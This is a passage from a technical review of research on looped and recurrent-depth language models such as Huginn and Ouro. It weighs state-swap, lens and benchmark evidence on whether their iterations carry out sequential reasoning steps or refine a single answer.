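The word overlap between the noisy and clean answers is only 0.63. This can happen even if Huginn's iterations remove most of the starting state's influence, because a small remaining difference can change one word where two candidates are almost tied, and the answers continue differently from there. Averaged over the whole answer, the gap between the noisy and clean states shrank only to 93% to 97% of its size at the first iteration. But this average includes the tokens after the two texts diverged, whose states would differ even without noise. At the beginning of the answer, Huginn's predictions in the two runs were close.

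### Does a short memory rule out steps?

Even if Huginn's state retains information for only about two iterations, it could still carry out a chain of reasoning steps, because an intermediate result has to last only until the next step uses it. In the two-slot example loop for (3 + 4) × 5, changing the injected prompt to (2 + 4) × 5 would turn the 7 into 6 after one iteration and the 35 into 30 after two. This loop computes in two distinct steps, yet two iterations after the change its state contains nothing from the old prompt.

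A short memory limits how long a chain can be. When Wang and Reid swapped the prompt at iteration 12, Huginn had four iterations left and started them from a state that belonged to a different question, but it still answered the new prompt correctly. For these prompts, four iterations (16 layers) are therefore enough for the whole computation, whatever the state contained before. Any chain must fit into those four iterations, and the first twelve contribute nothing essential.

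The memory may last longer in parts of the state other than the answer. If the distance to the new endpoint shrank at the rate in *FlyingStart*, 56% of it would remain after two iterations and 32% after four. The answer would have changed while much of that distance remained, and information that the lens cannot decode could last longer.

A loop with input injection can still carry a result through many steps. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied small looped transformers that follow a sequence of links from one entity to the next. In one of their designs, a re-read loop, the state at the answer position holds the current entity, and each iteration applies the next link to it. When they replaced this state with one from another example, the network applied the original example's next link to the other example's entity, even at steps beyond the lengths it had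 seen in training.

In the prompt-swapping experiment, Huginn's output always fitted the new question after the swap at iteration 12. If Huginn had been partway through a chain and held a running result of this kind, it would have applied the new prompt's remaining steps to the old prompt's intermediate result, and the output would often have fitted neither question.

The two kinds of loop also differ in how well they recover from errors. In the re-read design that Liang and colleagues examined, a trajectory that went wrong showed no sustained recovery, because each step builds on the last and the network has no correct result to return to. Huginn recovers well, which suggests that its answers to simple questions do not depend on a long series of earlier results.

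Two more studies of small looped transformers confirm that state swaps can detect a chain where one exists. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026), the networks had to track the state of a simple machine through 32 actions. The experimenters copied a single vector from one run into another at the eighth action and eighth iteration. In all ten networks and all 237 pairs of inputs, every later machine state and output then followed the run the vector came from. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports similar swaps on chains of ten facts in a network that ran six iterations. A swap at one of the first five iterations produced the final answer implied by the other chain in 79% to 99% of cases.

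Neither result shows that Huginn works this way, because all these networks were trained on problems that consist of steps. But the results do show what kind of evidence is missing for Huginn. The published prompt swaps used short prompts that differ in one word, so they don't test problems that need many iterations. The sum 732 + 359 would be a better test, because von Busch found that the third digit of Huginn's answer became correct only at iteration 23. If swapping in a new sum at iteration 20 produced that sum's correct third digit within four iterations, most of the original 23 iterations were not spent on steps that had to happen in order. If it took another twenty or so, the loop would have been starting a long computation again.

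### Moving queries between Ouro's iterations

Because the same layers run at every iteration, an experimenter can also insert part of a late iteration at the same place in an early one. Mu and Wang (2026) did this with Ouro in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent experiment on Huginn.

The prompts describe four people, four boxes and four colours, in sentences such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue". The question "What color is in Bob's box?" takes two steps, and the box is the intermediate result. After one iteration, both sizes of Ouro could answer nearly all the one-step questions, but the 1.4B model got 42% of the two-step questions wrong and the 2.6B model got 35% wrong.

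Mu and Wang transplanted queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a token attends to, from iteration 3 into the same layers and attention heads in iteration 1. They did this only at the last token of the prompt and left everything at earlier positions unchanged. They tested questions that the model got wrong after one iteration and right after three. With the transplant, the smaller model answered 90% of these correctly after one iteration, and the larger one 97%. With queries from a different question, accuracy was 24% and 21%, about the same as guessing among four colours.

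To see what the queries carried, they transplanted them between two scenes in which the same person has different boxes. If the queries contain the answer, the model should name the colour from the first scene. If they contain the box, it should name that box's colour in the second scene. The two models named the box's colour in the second scene in 45% and 48% of cases, and the first scene's answer in 13% and 8%. In the larger model, another 35% of replies followed the position of the relevant line in the text.

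This is the best evidence so far that a pretrained looped model uses an intermediate result to find a final one, and that its first iteration often fails to do so. Holding the queries at their first-iteration values in later iterations also removed all the improvement on two-step questions.

The transplant result does not establish a chain across iterations, because iteration 3 has enough layers to identify the box and look up the colour by itself. The transplant also supplies new queries at every layer, which is much more than a single result passed from one step to the next. Mu and Wang say they do not know where the model identifies the box, and that their patched states are hybrids the model never produces on its own.

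The effect was much weaker on questions about real passages. In the smaller model, the transplant corrected 7% of the errors, compared with 6% for queries from an unrelated question. In the larger model, it corrected 34%, compared with 19%, and repeating the test on new questions gave 32% and 24%. When queries were transplanted between passages, the larger model followed the other question's intermediate result in 28% of cases, but queries from an unrelated question produced the same choice in 26%.

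## What extra iterations do to accuracy

Scores should jump at some threshold value of r if the loop works in steps, and rise gradually if it refines an answer. Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn on standard benchmarks at four values of r. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 50% on WinoGrande and 25% on the other tests.

| Benchmark | r = 4 | r = 8 | r = 16 | r = 32 |
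| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciQ (science facts) | 84.8 | 91.5 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 57.2 | 66.1 | 68.4 | 69.9 |
| ARC challenge | 23.0 | 32.5 | 34.4 | 38.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 36.1 | 45.1 | 48.7 | 65.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 18.6 | 22.0 | 24.0 | 38.8 |
| MMLU | 23.3 | 24.9 | 29.2 | 31.4 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 55.2 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 59.4 |

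Geiping and colleagues concluded from a separate plot that HellaSwag needs only 8 iterations to get close to its peak, but the table shows a 20-point gap between r = 8 and r = 32. A difference in scoring could explain this conflict. Evaluations often divide an option's log-probability by its length so that long options are not at a disadvantage, and this correction greatly affects scores on HellaSwag and OpenBookQA. Geiping and colleagues say they report corrected scores where these exist, but the scores in the first three columns look uncorrected. On MMLU and WinoGrande, which have no corrected version, accuracy rises only about two points from 16 to 32 iterations.

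On the ARC challenge set, accuracy levels off after 8 to 12 iterations if the prompt contains no worked examples, after about 20 with one example, and after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. Geiping and colleagues take this to mean that the model uses the extra iterations to reason about the information in the examples. A refining loop might also need longer to settle when it has more text to combine. The test questions are the same in all three cases, so the point where accuracy levels off cannot be a count of the steps a question requires.

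### The cost of halving the depth

Benchmark scores only register whether an answer is right. The next-token loss is more sensitive because it also registers how probable the right token was. If a model gives the right token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the unit is the nat. Dau and colleagues measured Huginn's average loss on 200 held-out mathematical documents:

| r | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
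| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss in nats | 2.994 | 2.249 | 1.590 | 1.238 | 1.1546 | 1.1528 |

On this text, increasing Huginn's iterations from 1 to 16 makes the right token about six times as probable on (geometric) average. Going from 16 to 32 improves the loss by only 0.0018 nats, which makes the right token 0.18% more probable.

A few tokens could still need the later iterations without changing the average loss much. If one token in a thousand lost 1.8 nats, so that its probability fell to a sixth, and the others lost nothing, the average would also rise by 0.0018. The digit in von Busch's sum that became correct only at iteration 23 would be such a token. But if most mathematical text depended on reasoning done in the later iterations, the average would rise by more than this.

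Stopping a loop early can also raise the loss even when no necessary computation is missing, because the output layers may never have learned to read such early states. To test for this, Dau and colleagues divided the scores by a number T, fitted separately at each depth, before converting them into probabilities. A T of 1 means the model's confidence needs no correction. In Sona, their own model, T was 1.45 after one block application, and the correction removed about a quarter of the loss gap between one application and eight. In Huginn, T stayed between 0.94 and 0.99 at every depth, and the correction changed the gap by less than 1%. Huginn's coda is therefore not systematically over- or underconfident after a short run.

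### Huginn and its fixed-depth twin

Geiping and colleagues also trained a model identical to Huginn except that it goes through the recurrent block only once. They stopped after 180 billion tokens, so the fair comparison is with Huginn at the same point in training. The GSM8K column gives the share of answers that were correct and exactly in the required format when the models wrote out their steps.

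| Model | Tokens | Layers run | ARC-Easy | ARC challenge | HellaSwag | SciQ | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-depth twin | 180 billion | 8 | 46.4 | 27.0 | 37.3 | 73.2 | 1.8 |
| Huginn, r = 1 | 180 billion | 8 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 29.2 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Huginn, r = 32 | 180 billion | 132 | 53.6 | 29.2 | 48.8 | 80.6 | 9.0 |
| Huginn, r = 1 | 800 billion | 8 | 34.9 | 24.1 | 29.3 | 47.1 | 0.0 |
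| Huginn, r = 32 | 800 billion | 132 | 69.9 | 38.2 | 65.2 | 93.5 | 34.8 |

At r = 32, Huginn beats its twin on all five tests, and its GSM8K score is five times as high. It leads by 7.4 points on SciQ and by 2.2 on the ARC challenge set. These numbers don't fit well with Geiping and colleagues' claim that the advantage is especially pronounced on harder tasks, such as the ARC challenge set, and that the two models are more similar on SciQ. Only the GSM8K result clearly supports the claim about harder tasks.

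Huginn at r = 32 also runs more than 16 times as many layers per token as the twin, and it did so on average throughout training. The comparison therefore shows that a loop can turn extra computation into accuracy without extra parameters, but not that it uses computation better than a larger ordinary model would. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took nearly as much computation per token as training a 32-billion-parameter transformer. They describe Huginn as roughly comparable to OLMo-7B, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model trained on three times as many tokens.

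At r = 1, Huginn does worse than the twin, although both run eight layers, and it hardly improved between 180 and 800 billion training tokens. Geiping and colleagues conclude that the later improvements are encoded entirely in the iterations. GSM8K accuracy at r = 1 is zero, but this doesn't show that grade-school problems need more than one iteration per token, because Huginn had little or no training at r = 1. Under the formula that set the number of iterations in training, each step had about a 1 in 80,000 chance of using a single iteration, and training lasted only 47,000 steps. Only about one step in a thousand used four iterations or fewer.

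Training with few iterations can greatly improve a model's predictions at low iteration counts. When Dau and colleagues trained Sona for 1,000 steps with random iteration counts, its loss after a single application fell from about 2.8 nats to 1.7, and the gap between one application and eight shrank from 1.40 to 0.12, though the loss at full depth rose by 0.14. The model could learn to do in one application most of what the other seven had seemed to contribute. Nobody has published the same experiment on Huginn, whose curve at low r may be steep partly because it had little training with so few iterations.

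### GSM8K without written steps

In the GSM8K results above, Huginn wrote out its working, so it never had to solve a whole problem in the iterations between two tokens. To force it to do this, Lu and colleagues changed the system message to suppress written steps. They kept eight examples in the prompt.

| r | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K accuracy | 3.11% | 4.47% | 4.78% | 4.93% | 4.70% | 4.93% | 4.62% |

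On the 1,319 test questions, the model gets 24 more right at r = 32 than at r = 4. It has already gained 18 of these by r = 8, and the differences after that are within sampling error.

For comparison, Lu and colleagues cite accuracies for Huginn with written steps at 64 iterations of 24.87% under strict matching and 38.13% under flexible matching, which accepts answers in other formats. The Huginn paper reports the same two scores, but at 32 iterations. It lists them separately from the test with eight worked examples, on which Huginn scored 34.80% and 42.08%. Those higher scores are the closer match for an experiment with eight examples, and they make the benefit of written steps look even larger.

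Iterations raise accuracy from 0% to 35% when the model writes out its steps, but add less than two points when it doesn't. Both results make sense if iterations mainly improve the prediction of each written token. Suppose that a solution contains ten tokens that must all be right, and that errors are independent. If the model gets each token right 60% of the time, it solves 0.6¹⁰ of the problems, or 0.6%. If extra iterations raise the accuracy on each token to 90%, it solves 35%, even though no iteration has replaced a written step. The same arithmetic can make a gradual improvement look like a threshold, so a sudden rise in GSM8K accuracy at some r would not show that the model had just reached enough iterations for the number of steps in the problem.

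Without written steps, the model has to get from the question to the answer before it writes its first token. The amount of computation does not seem to be the limit, since accuracy is still below 5% at r = 256, where a token passes through 1,028 layers, about as many as eight written tokens together at r = 32. Written numbers also have an advantage in Huginn because they become part of the injected prompt. Judging by Wang and Reid's experiments, a number held only in the state may fade within about two iterations.

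Lu and colleagues' result is strong evidence that Huginn's loop doesn't replace written reasoning, but weaker evidence about what loops could do. Worked solutions are common in mathematical text, and direct answers to long word problems are presumably much rarer, so training may have done little to teach Huginn to do the whole calculation without writing out the steps.

### Which iteration predicts best

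Olszowiec and colleagues measured how often each iteration of eight looped models correctly predicted the next token of the prompt. The accuracies below are averages over five sets of prompts. The last two columns compare the first iteration with the last.

| Model (iterations run) | First iteration | Best | Last | Wrong → right | Right → wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huginn (16) | 45.4% | 62.2% | 62.0% | 19.1% | 2.5% |
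| LoopUS (20) | 24.0% | 42.1% | 42.0% | 20.1% | 2.1% |
| Parcae-1.3B (8) | 36.8% | 40.4% | 40.2% | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2 (16) | 43.7% | 45.5% | 45.3% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| Ouro-1.4B (6) | 53.4% | 60.5% | 58.0% | 7.0% | 2.4% |
| Ouro-2.6B (6) | 56.1% | 60.4% | 60.2% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking (6) | 48.4% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking (6) | 47.6% | 48.6% | 45.2% | 3.9% | 6.3% |

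Huginn makes 95% of its accuracy gain by iteration 8 to 10 and doesn't get worse afterwards. The two models built from ordinary transformers gain little from long loops. Retrofitted OLMo-2 improves by less than two points in total. LoopUS improves by 18 points, almost all of them from the second iteration, and the next 18 iterations add practically nothing.

The base Ouro models, which were trained with four iterations, are most accurate at the third or fourth. Running two iterations past the fourth lowers the smaller model's accuracy by 2.5 points but the larger model's by only 0.2. Olszowiec and colleagues conclude that Ouro learned "a four-step pipeline, not a process that keeps improving". This describes the smaller model better than the larger one, whose accuracy barely changes after the fourth iteration.

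The reasoning-tuned versions do worse on this test at the last iteration than at the first, but Olszowiec and colleagues point out that it measures how well a model reads the prompt, not how well it solves problems. Developers often apply the loss only to a model's replies when they tune it for reasoning. If Ouro's developers did the same, the later iterations may have become specialised in writing replies, and a decline on user prompts would not imply a decline on answers.

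### Overwriting correct predictions

A later iteration can replace a correct prediction with a wrong one. Fu, You and colleagues (2025) call this latent overthinking in *Think-at-Hard*. They trained a two-iteration Ouro-style model, starting from Qwen3-1.7B. On held-out reasoning text, the first iteration predicted 73.1% of tokens correctly. The second corrected another 8.7% of all tokens but turned 2.1% from right to wrong, raising accuracy to 79.7%. An ideal rule that ran the second iteration only where the first was wrong reached 81.8%, because it kept the corrections and avoided the new errors.

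When the model writes its own text, there is no correct next token to compare against, so Fu and colleagues used the predictions of a larger model, Qwen3-8B, instead. Accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 40.6% to 47.9%. However, the smaller model keeps its first prediction only when Qwen3-8B agrees with it, so information from the larger model enters the answer. Some of the 7.3-point gain may therefore come from Qwen3-8B rather than from avoiding harmful iterations.

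They then trained a model that selects which tokens get another iteration. It skips the extra iterations on 93% of tokens. It scores 3.8 to 4.4 points higher than looped models that have the same number of parameters and always iterate, and 3.0 to 3.8 points higher than ordinary models without a loop. On average, then, the models that always iterated did slightly worse than models that never looped, even though the 1.7B one predicted better at its second iteration than at its first. Accuracy can therefore rise across a looped model's iterations even when the loop doesn't improve on an ordinary model, for example because training moved work from the first iteration into the later ones.

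Total accuracy also doesn't show how many answers change. Between iterations 1 and 32, Huginn changed 103 of its answers to Luo and Yu's 128 ARC questions, but the number of correct answers changed by only one. A flat accuracy curve may therefore come from a loop that has settled or from one that keeps changing its answers without improving them.

Olszowiec and colleagues found that on 3% to 11% of prompt tokens, some iteration predicted the right token but the last one did not. In Huginn, at least one of the 16 iterations was right on 70.3% of tokens, including those the last iteration got right. A correct prediction at an earlier iteration doesn't necessarily mean the model knew the token and then lost it, because a model that alternates between plausible words has several chances to predict the right one. A majority vote over the iterations was never more accurate than the best single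 iteration.

### Running far past the trained depth

Small looped networks can decline much more sharply than Ouro. This failure is called "overthinking", a term that *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) traces to Bansal and colleagues, who reduced it in 2022 by injecting the input again at every iteration. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, looped transformers trained with a loss only on their final output got 100% of test inputs right at the number of iterations used in training, but only 22.3% at iteration 64. In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026), a network for hard sudoku puzzles peaked at 62.2% accuracy after 468 layers and fell to 58.1% after 1,872. A second network, which carries forward a weighted summary of earlier states instead of only the latest one, kept improving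 over the same range and reached 90.9%.

Huginn showed no such decline in Lu and colleagues' test with up to 256 iterations or in the ARC runs with up to 1,024. One would expect this of a loop whose states settle.

Accuracy can also fall because a model keeps writing until it runs out of tokens. *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026) describes a looped model that often did this when run beyond its trained depth. It kept checking work it had already finished, frequently writing "Wait" and "Hmm". A benchmark would count such a reply as wrong even if the model had found the right answer early on. Editing the weights, without retraining, removed nearly all of these words.

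### Different processes with the same curve

Even an accuracy curve with no problems of scoring or practice can fit both accounts of the loop. For example, if half the problems on a test need two steps and half need four, a loop that performs one step per iteration scores 0%, 50%, 50% and 100% after its first four iterations.

A loop that only refines a guess can produce the same scores. It starts with a guess at the answer, halves the error at every iteration and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. If its first guess is off by 1.5 on the short problems and by 6 on the long ones, the error falls below 0.5 after two iterations on the short problems and after four on the long ones. This loop therefore also scores 0%, 50%, 50% and 100%, although it never computes an intermediate result. The curves match because the first guess is further off on problems with more steps.

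Separating the two would require problems that differ in how many steps they need but start from equally bad initial guesses. GSM8K and ARC don't control for this. It is also unclear how many steps a given model needs to answer their questions, since it may have memorised the answer or some of the intermediate facts.

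## Recurrent networks trained on tasks whose steps are known

In a synthetic task, an experimenter knows how many steps a question takes and can calculate every intermediate result and look for it in the network's states. Networks trained on such tasks can serve as a positive control for the studies of Huginn. If the usual methods missed a sequence of steps in a network known to carry one out, their failure to find one in Huginn would be little evidence that it has none.

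### What a loop can represent

In principle, a looped transformer can reproduce a written chain of thought. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that if an ordinary transformer with L layers reads a prompt of fixed length and writes m tokens of reasoning, always choosing the most probable one, then some looped transformer gives the same output after m iterations. The looped block needs only a constant number of layers more than L, a slightly wider state and a few extra attention heads. The prompt must end with m dummy tokens.

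The dummy tokens are placeholders for the reasoning. For (3 + 4) × 5, the first iteration would write "7" into the first placeholder, and the second iteration would write "35" into the next. Attention copies the block's output at each position to the following position, and a feed-forward network turns that output into the embedding of its most probable token. A counter stored at every position tracks the iteration so that filled placeholders keep their contents.

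This proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them, and its set-up differs from Huginn's, whose prompts contain no blanks. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes an even more general construction by Giannou and colleagues, in which a loop with hand-set weights executes a program written in its input. This construction does not show that a trained language model runs programs.

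A looped network can also use fewer iterations than the task has steps. In the p-hop task, a network finds an earlier occurrence of the current letter in a text, moves to the letter after it, and repeats this p times. Saunshi and colleagues showed that a single layer can do this in ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 iterations, because it can join hops in pairs, then join the pairs, and so on. They also trained a single layer with six iterations, one fewer than the seven their construction uses for 32 hops. It solved 32-hop problems 99.5% of the time, compared with 49.0% for a single layer run once.

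Training can also fail to teach a looped network a procedure that it could represent. *DiscoLoop* (2026) gave a looped transformer exactly two iterations for questions that combine two stored facts. The natural solution is to retrieve the connecting entity in the first iteration and the answer in the second. The network partly learned to combine facts, but its accuracy stayed far from perfect, especially on questions unlike those in training. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) had more success with similar questions. Extra iterations let its networks follow longer chains than any in the training data, but too many made the predictions worse.

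### Prefix sums, bit by bit

The early evidence for learned procedures comes from recurrent convolutional networks, which are not language models. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained them to compute prefix sums, which here means the running parity of a string of bits, so the input 1, 0, 0, 1 gives 1, 1, 1, 0.

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained one network on 32-bit strings with ten iterations, then ran it on a 40-bit string and plotted its confidence in every output bit after each iteration. The early bits settled first, and the last ones settled only at the eleventh and final iteration. They compare this to a simple program that works through the string from beginning to end.

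The architecture may be partly responsible for this pattern, because a convolutional layer combines only neighbouring positions. If its filters are three bits wide, four layers carry information four positions further per iteration. In a 40-bit string, the last bit then can't depend on the first until about the ninth iteration, whatever the network has learned. Transformers don't have this limit, because attention can reach across the whole string in one layer. The same pattern in a transformer would therefore be better evidence of a learned procedure.

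Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, extended the method by injecting the input at every iteration and training the networks to continue from partly finished states, which discourages behaviour tied to a particular iteration number. After training on 32-bit strings with at most 30 iterations, these networks solved 97% of 512-bit strings in about 200 iterations. Networks without injection solved at most a few.

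In one test, Bansal and colleagues let a network solve a 48-bit string, flipped one input bit after 50 iterations, and measured how long the network took to correct its output. The recovery time fell linearly as the flipped bit moved towards the end of the string, as expected if the correction travels along the string. On mazes, networks with injection also recovered when the researchers replaced the networks' states with zeros or with states from a different maze.

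Huginn also recovers when its state is damaged or replaced with one from another prompt. Evidently, a network can recover this way and still need many iterations to complete its task. Measuring how recovery time changes with the length of the problem is more informative than testing only whether the network recovers.

### Mazes solved without reaching a fixed point

Bansal and colleagues also trained networks to mark the route through 9 × 9 mazes. With more iterations, the best networks solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes and 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201 × 201. The state changed less as the iterations went on, and Bansal and colleagues concluded that the networks converge to fixed points.

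In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) ran one of these networks for 3,400 iterations and examined the last 400 states. They used topological data analysis to join nearby states and count the separate pieces and loops in the resulting shape. A fixed point appears as one piece with no loops.

For 98 of 100 mazes of size 59 × 59, the states formed two pieces and no loops, meaning that the state jumped back and forth between two points. For the other two mazes, it alternated between two loops. The state reached a fixed point only in the smallest mazes, and only for 15 out of 100 of those. Yet with 3,000 iterations the network solved every test maze up to 99 × 99, provided that the start was at a dead end, as in training. A network from Anil and colleagues always reached a fixed point in these tests but failed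 to solve some of the larger mazes.

As in Anil and colleagues' cycling maze network, the cycles did not harm the answer. There is no evidence that they helped either, since Knutson and colleagues found no correlation between the shape of the final states and accuracy.

They also tried to identify the network's algorithm. Dead-end filling solves a maze by blocking off passages that lead nowhere until only the route is left. On 143,000 mazes, the network's output matched this algorithm's 98.8% of the time, including on mazes with loops, where both wrongly left the loops in the solution. However, the network's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% when the start could have several exits, a change that would not affect dead-end filling. The network therefore imitates the algorithm well only when the start has a single exit, as in its training mazes.

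The two accounts of the loop are hard to tell apart using mazes and prefix sums, because all the intermediate results are part of the final output. Each round of dead-end filling is both a step in an algorithm and an improvement to a draft of the finished map. A better test would use a task with intermediate results that the network never has to output.

### Following a chain of links

*Inside the Loop* trains a recurrent network on a task whose steps are known. The prompt lists, in random order, the links of a ring of 16 numbered nodes, and the network has to name the node it reaches after following a given number of links. The training loss does not include the nodes along the way. The main network has four layers and eight iterations, with no prelude, coda or input injection. Unlike Huginn, it receives the iteration number.

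On eight-link problems, later nodes became readable to probes at later iterations. The network took about two iterations to follow the first link and later made up the delay by following two links in one iteration. A network with eight layers and four iterations followed several links per iteration. A network with sixteen iterations followed every link of a twelve-link problem in order, although going round the ring the other way would have taken four links.

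The researchers also used the logit lens to see which node the main network would output if the loop stopped early. In one training run, the fourth node had a probability of 53% after iteration 4, and the seventh had a probability of almost 100% after iteration 7. Nodes that the network had already passed never had a probability above 10%, although probes could still detect them for about two more iterations.

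This is the pattern Lu and colleagues looked for in Huginn. Even in these small networks, the logit lens showed the whole chain in only one training run for each number of iterations, while probes found it in most runs on four-link problems. *Inside the Loop* suggests that one reason for Lu and colleagues' result is that they used only lenses. Huginn's random iteration counts and truncated gradients may be another reason.

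An ordinary transformer with 32 separate layers also solved the task in four of five runs once the researchers lowered the learning rate, but its states looked quite different. On four-link problems, none of the nodes after the start was readable in the first 25 layers. All of them, including the answer, became readable between layers 26 and 30.

To check that the main network uses the nodes in its state, the researchers copied in states from a run that started elsewhere on the same ring. In two of three runs, copying after the second iteration or later always produced the other run's answer. They then tried a harder test, with states from a different ring. If the state held only the current node, the network should have continued from there along that node's ring, but it did so in only one of five runs. The copied state probably contains more than the current node, perhaps information about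 the other ring or the destination.

### How training sets the pace

In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave looped transformers a list of instructions for reordering a few objects. At each position, the network had to output the combined effect of all the instructions so far. In every network that learned the task with four objects, the correct outputs spread from the beginning of the list by a roughly constant number of positions per iteration.

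The training schedule determined that speed. Networks trained with two iterations per instruction advanced 0.51 positions per iteration, and those trained with one advanced 1.00. Networks trained with one iteration for every two or four instructions advanced 2.00 and 4.00. The networks went about as slowly as their training allowed, so there is no reason to expect one iteration to match one step as a person would count steps.

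A network for five objects, trained with one iteration per instruction, shows the clearest accuracy pattern. The table gives the share of positions with a correct output.

| Iterations run | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 instructions | 26% | 51% | 78% | 99% | – |
| 64 instructions | 13% | 26% | 38% | 51% | 64% |

Up to 32 iterations, accuracy is almost exactly the number of iterations divided by the number of instructions in the list. Nobody has published a comparable curve for Huginn.

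Zhang and colleagues propose measuring how the decision iteration grows with the length of the input. If it stays constant, the network is using a shortcut or refining all its outputs together. If it grows with the logarithm of the length, the network is combining instructions in pairs, as in the fast solution to the p-hop task. If it grows in proportion to the length, the network is working through the instructions in order. They also damaged the state at single positions, and the damage spread to later positions at the same speed as the correct outputs did.

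Other common tests did not reveal such differences. A separate experiment trained 64 networks on simpler tasks and checked whether skipping one iteration changed their answers. It never did in the 50 networks with enough solved examples, although the full set ranged from complete failure to complete success on longer inputs. All the networks had finished computing well before the last iteration, so they could lose one without changing their answers. For the same reason, Huginn's tolerance of changes late in the loop is not evidence of what it did in the first few iterations.

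High accuracy on a task with many steps is good evidence that a network carries out those steps only if the task has no shortcut. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) works out which tasks have one. Adding a list of numbers modulo 60 does, because a shallow circuit can compute the sum directly. When the task is to combine a sequence of arbitrary reorderings of five objects, a shallow circuit can do little more than count the reorderings that amount to an odd number of swaps. This count shows whether the result is odd or even, which raises the chance of guessing it correctly from 1 in 120 to 1 in 60. If all the reorderings are even and chosen at random, no shallow circuit does better than guessing.

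A network may not use a shortcut even when one exists. There is a shortcut for reorderings of four objects, but Zhang and colleagues' looped networks still worked through the list.

### CODI and the chain that keeps only its end

CODI models also compute in hidden vectors, but each step of their recurrence happens at a new position in the sequence, whereas each iteration of a recurrent-depth model replaces the state at the same position. An ordinary language model chooses a token and uses that token's embedding as the next input. For a fixed number of steps, CODI instead uses the hidden vector itself as the next input. Later positions can attend to all of these vectors, which are called continuous thoughts.

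To learn from written solutions, the same network also acts as a teacher that writes out the steps, and training pulls the hidden state just before the answer towards the teacher's. The small model in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* had six thoughts and worked on problems of the form

    s_1 = x_1
    s_t = s_{t-1} x_t + 1 (mod 50)

With three inputs, the only intermediate result is s_2. To find out where the model uses it, the researchers swapped in states from a problem with a different s_2 but the same last input. The swap changed the answer to the other problem's in 90% of cases at the token that opens the thoughts, 80% at the first thought, and 0.5% at the fifth. The model evidently had s_2 before its first thought, and s_2 stayed readable in all six thoughts, even after swapping it had stopped affecting the answer. The last input reached the answer position directly, by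 a separate route, and the model combined it with s_2 there.

With four inputs, the model usually formed both intermediate results in order. With five or more, only the last one or two results were readable, even in problems with 31 updates. Giving the model up to 20 thoughts did not reliably produce a longer chain.

A model can do the task with so little because many multipliers discard information. If the last multiplier is 25, for example, then 25s modulo 50 is 0 or 25, depending only on whether s is odd. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and discard some information in this way, so the answer depends mostly on the last few inputs. When the researchers used a prime modulus such as 41, no multiplier discarded anything. Accuracy fell sharply, and the late intermediate results were no longer readable. They found the same contrast in a task built from arbitrary lookup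 tables, so it isn't specific to multiplication.

The model mostly didn't need to carry out the other 30 steps of a 31-step problem to get the last intermediate result, so finding that result in its state doesn't show that it carried them out. The intermediate results also depended on the teacher's written steps. They remained when the researchers stopped matching hidden states, but disappeared when the researchers also removed the teacher's training.

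### What carries over to a model trained on general text

The case for a sequential procedure is strongest when several signs occur together, because each of them can mislead.

| Sign | How it can appear without a full chain | How a real chain can fail to show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intermediate results become readable in order | The architecture delays distant information, or the network computes only the last few results | The lens or probe cannot read the form in which the network stores them |
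| More steps require more iterations | A refining loop starts from a worse guess on longer problems | The network fits several steps into one iteration or combines them in pairs |
| A state from another problem brings that problem's answer | The copied state already contains the answer | Input injection restores the original problem |

This control weakens the negative lens result for Huginn, since the logit lens misses the full chain in most runs of small networks that do follow one, but it isn't positive evidence of a chain in Huginn. The small networks were trained on a single kind of problem with a definite right value at every step, and their number of iterations was mostly fixed or tied to input length. Training on the ring task also covered every chain length from 1 to 15. Huginn was trained on mixed text, where the next word usually doesn't depend on a long calculation, and its number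 of iterations was unrelated to the difficulty of the text. *Inside the Loop* accordingly doesn't claim that its staircase would form under ordinary pretraining.

Saunshi and colleagues found that looping helps with some reasoning tasks after training on general text. They trained a model with four layers looped six times and a model with 24 separate layers, each on 250 billion tokens. The looped model predicted text less well and recalled fewer facts, scoring 6.7% on questions without a reference text, against 11.2% for the 24-layer model. But it scored higher on small puzzles such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?", with 56.9% against 47.5%. Even the hardest of these puzzles takes only two lookups, and one pass through the four layers may be enough for both, so the higher score doesn't show that the model uses a separate iteration for each lookup.
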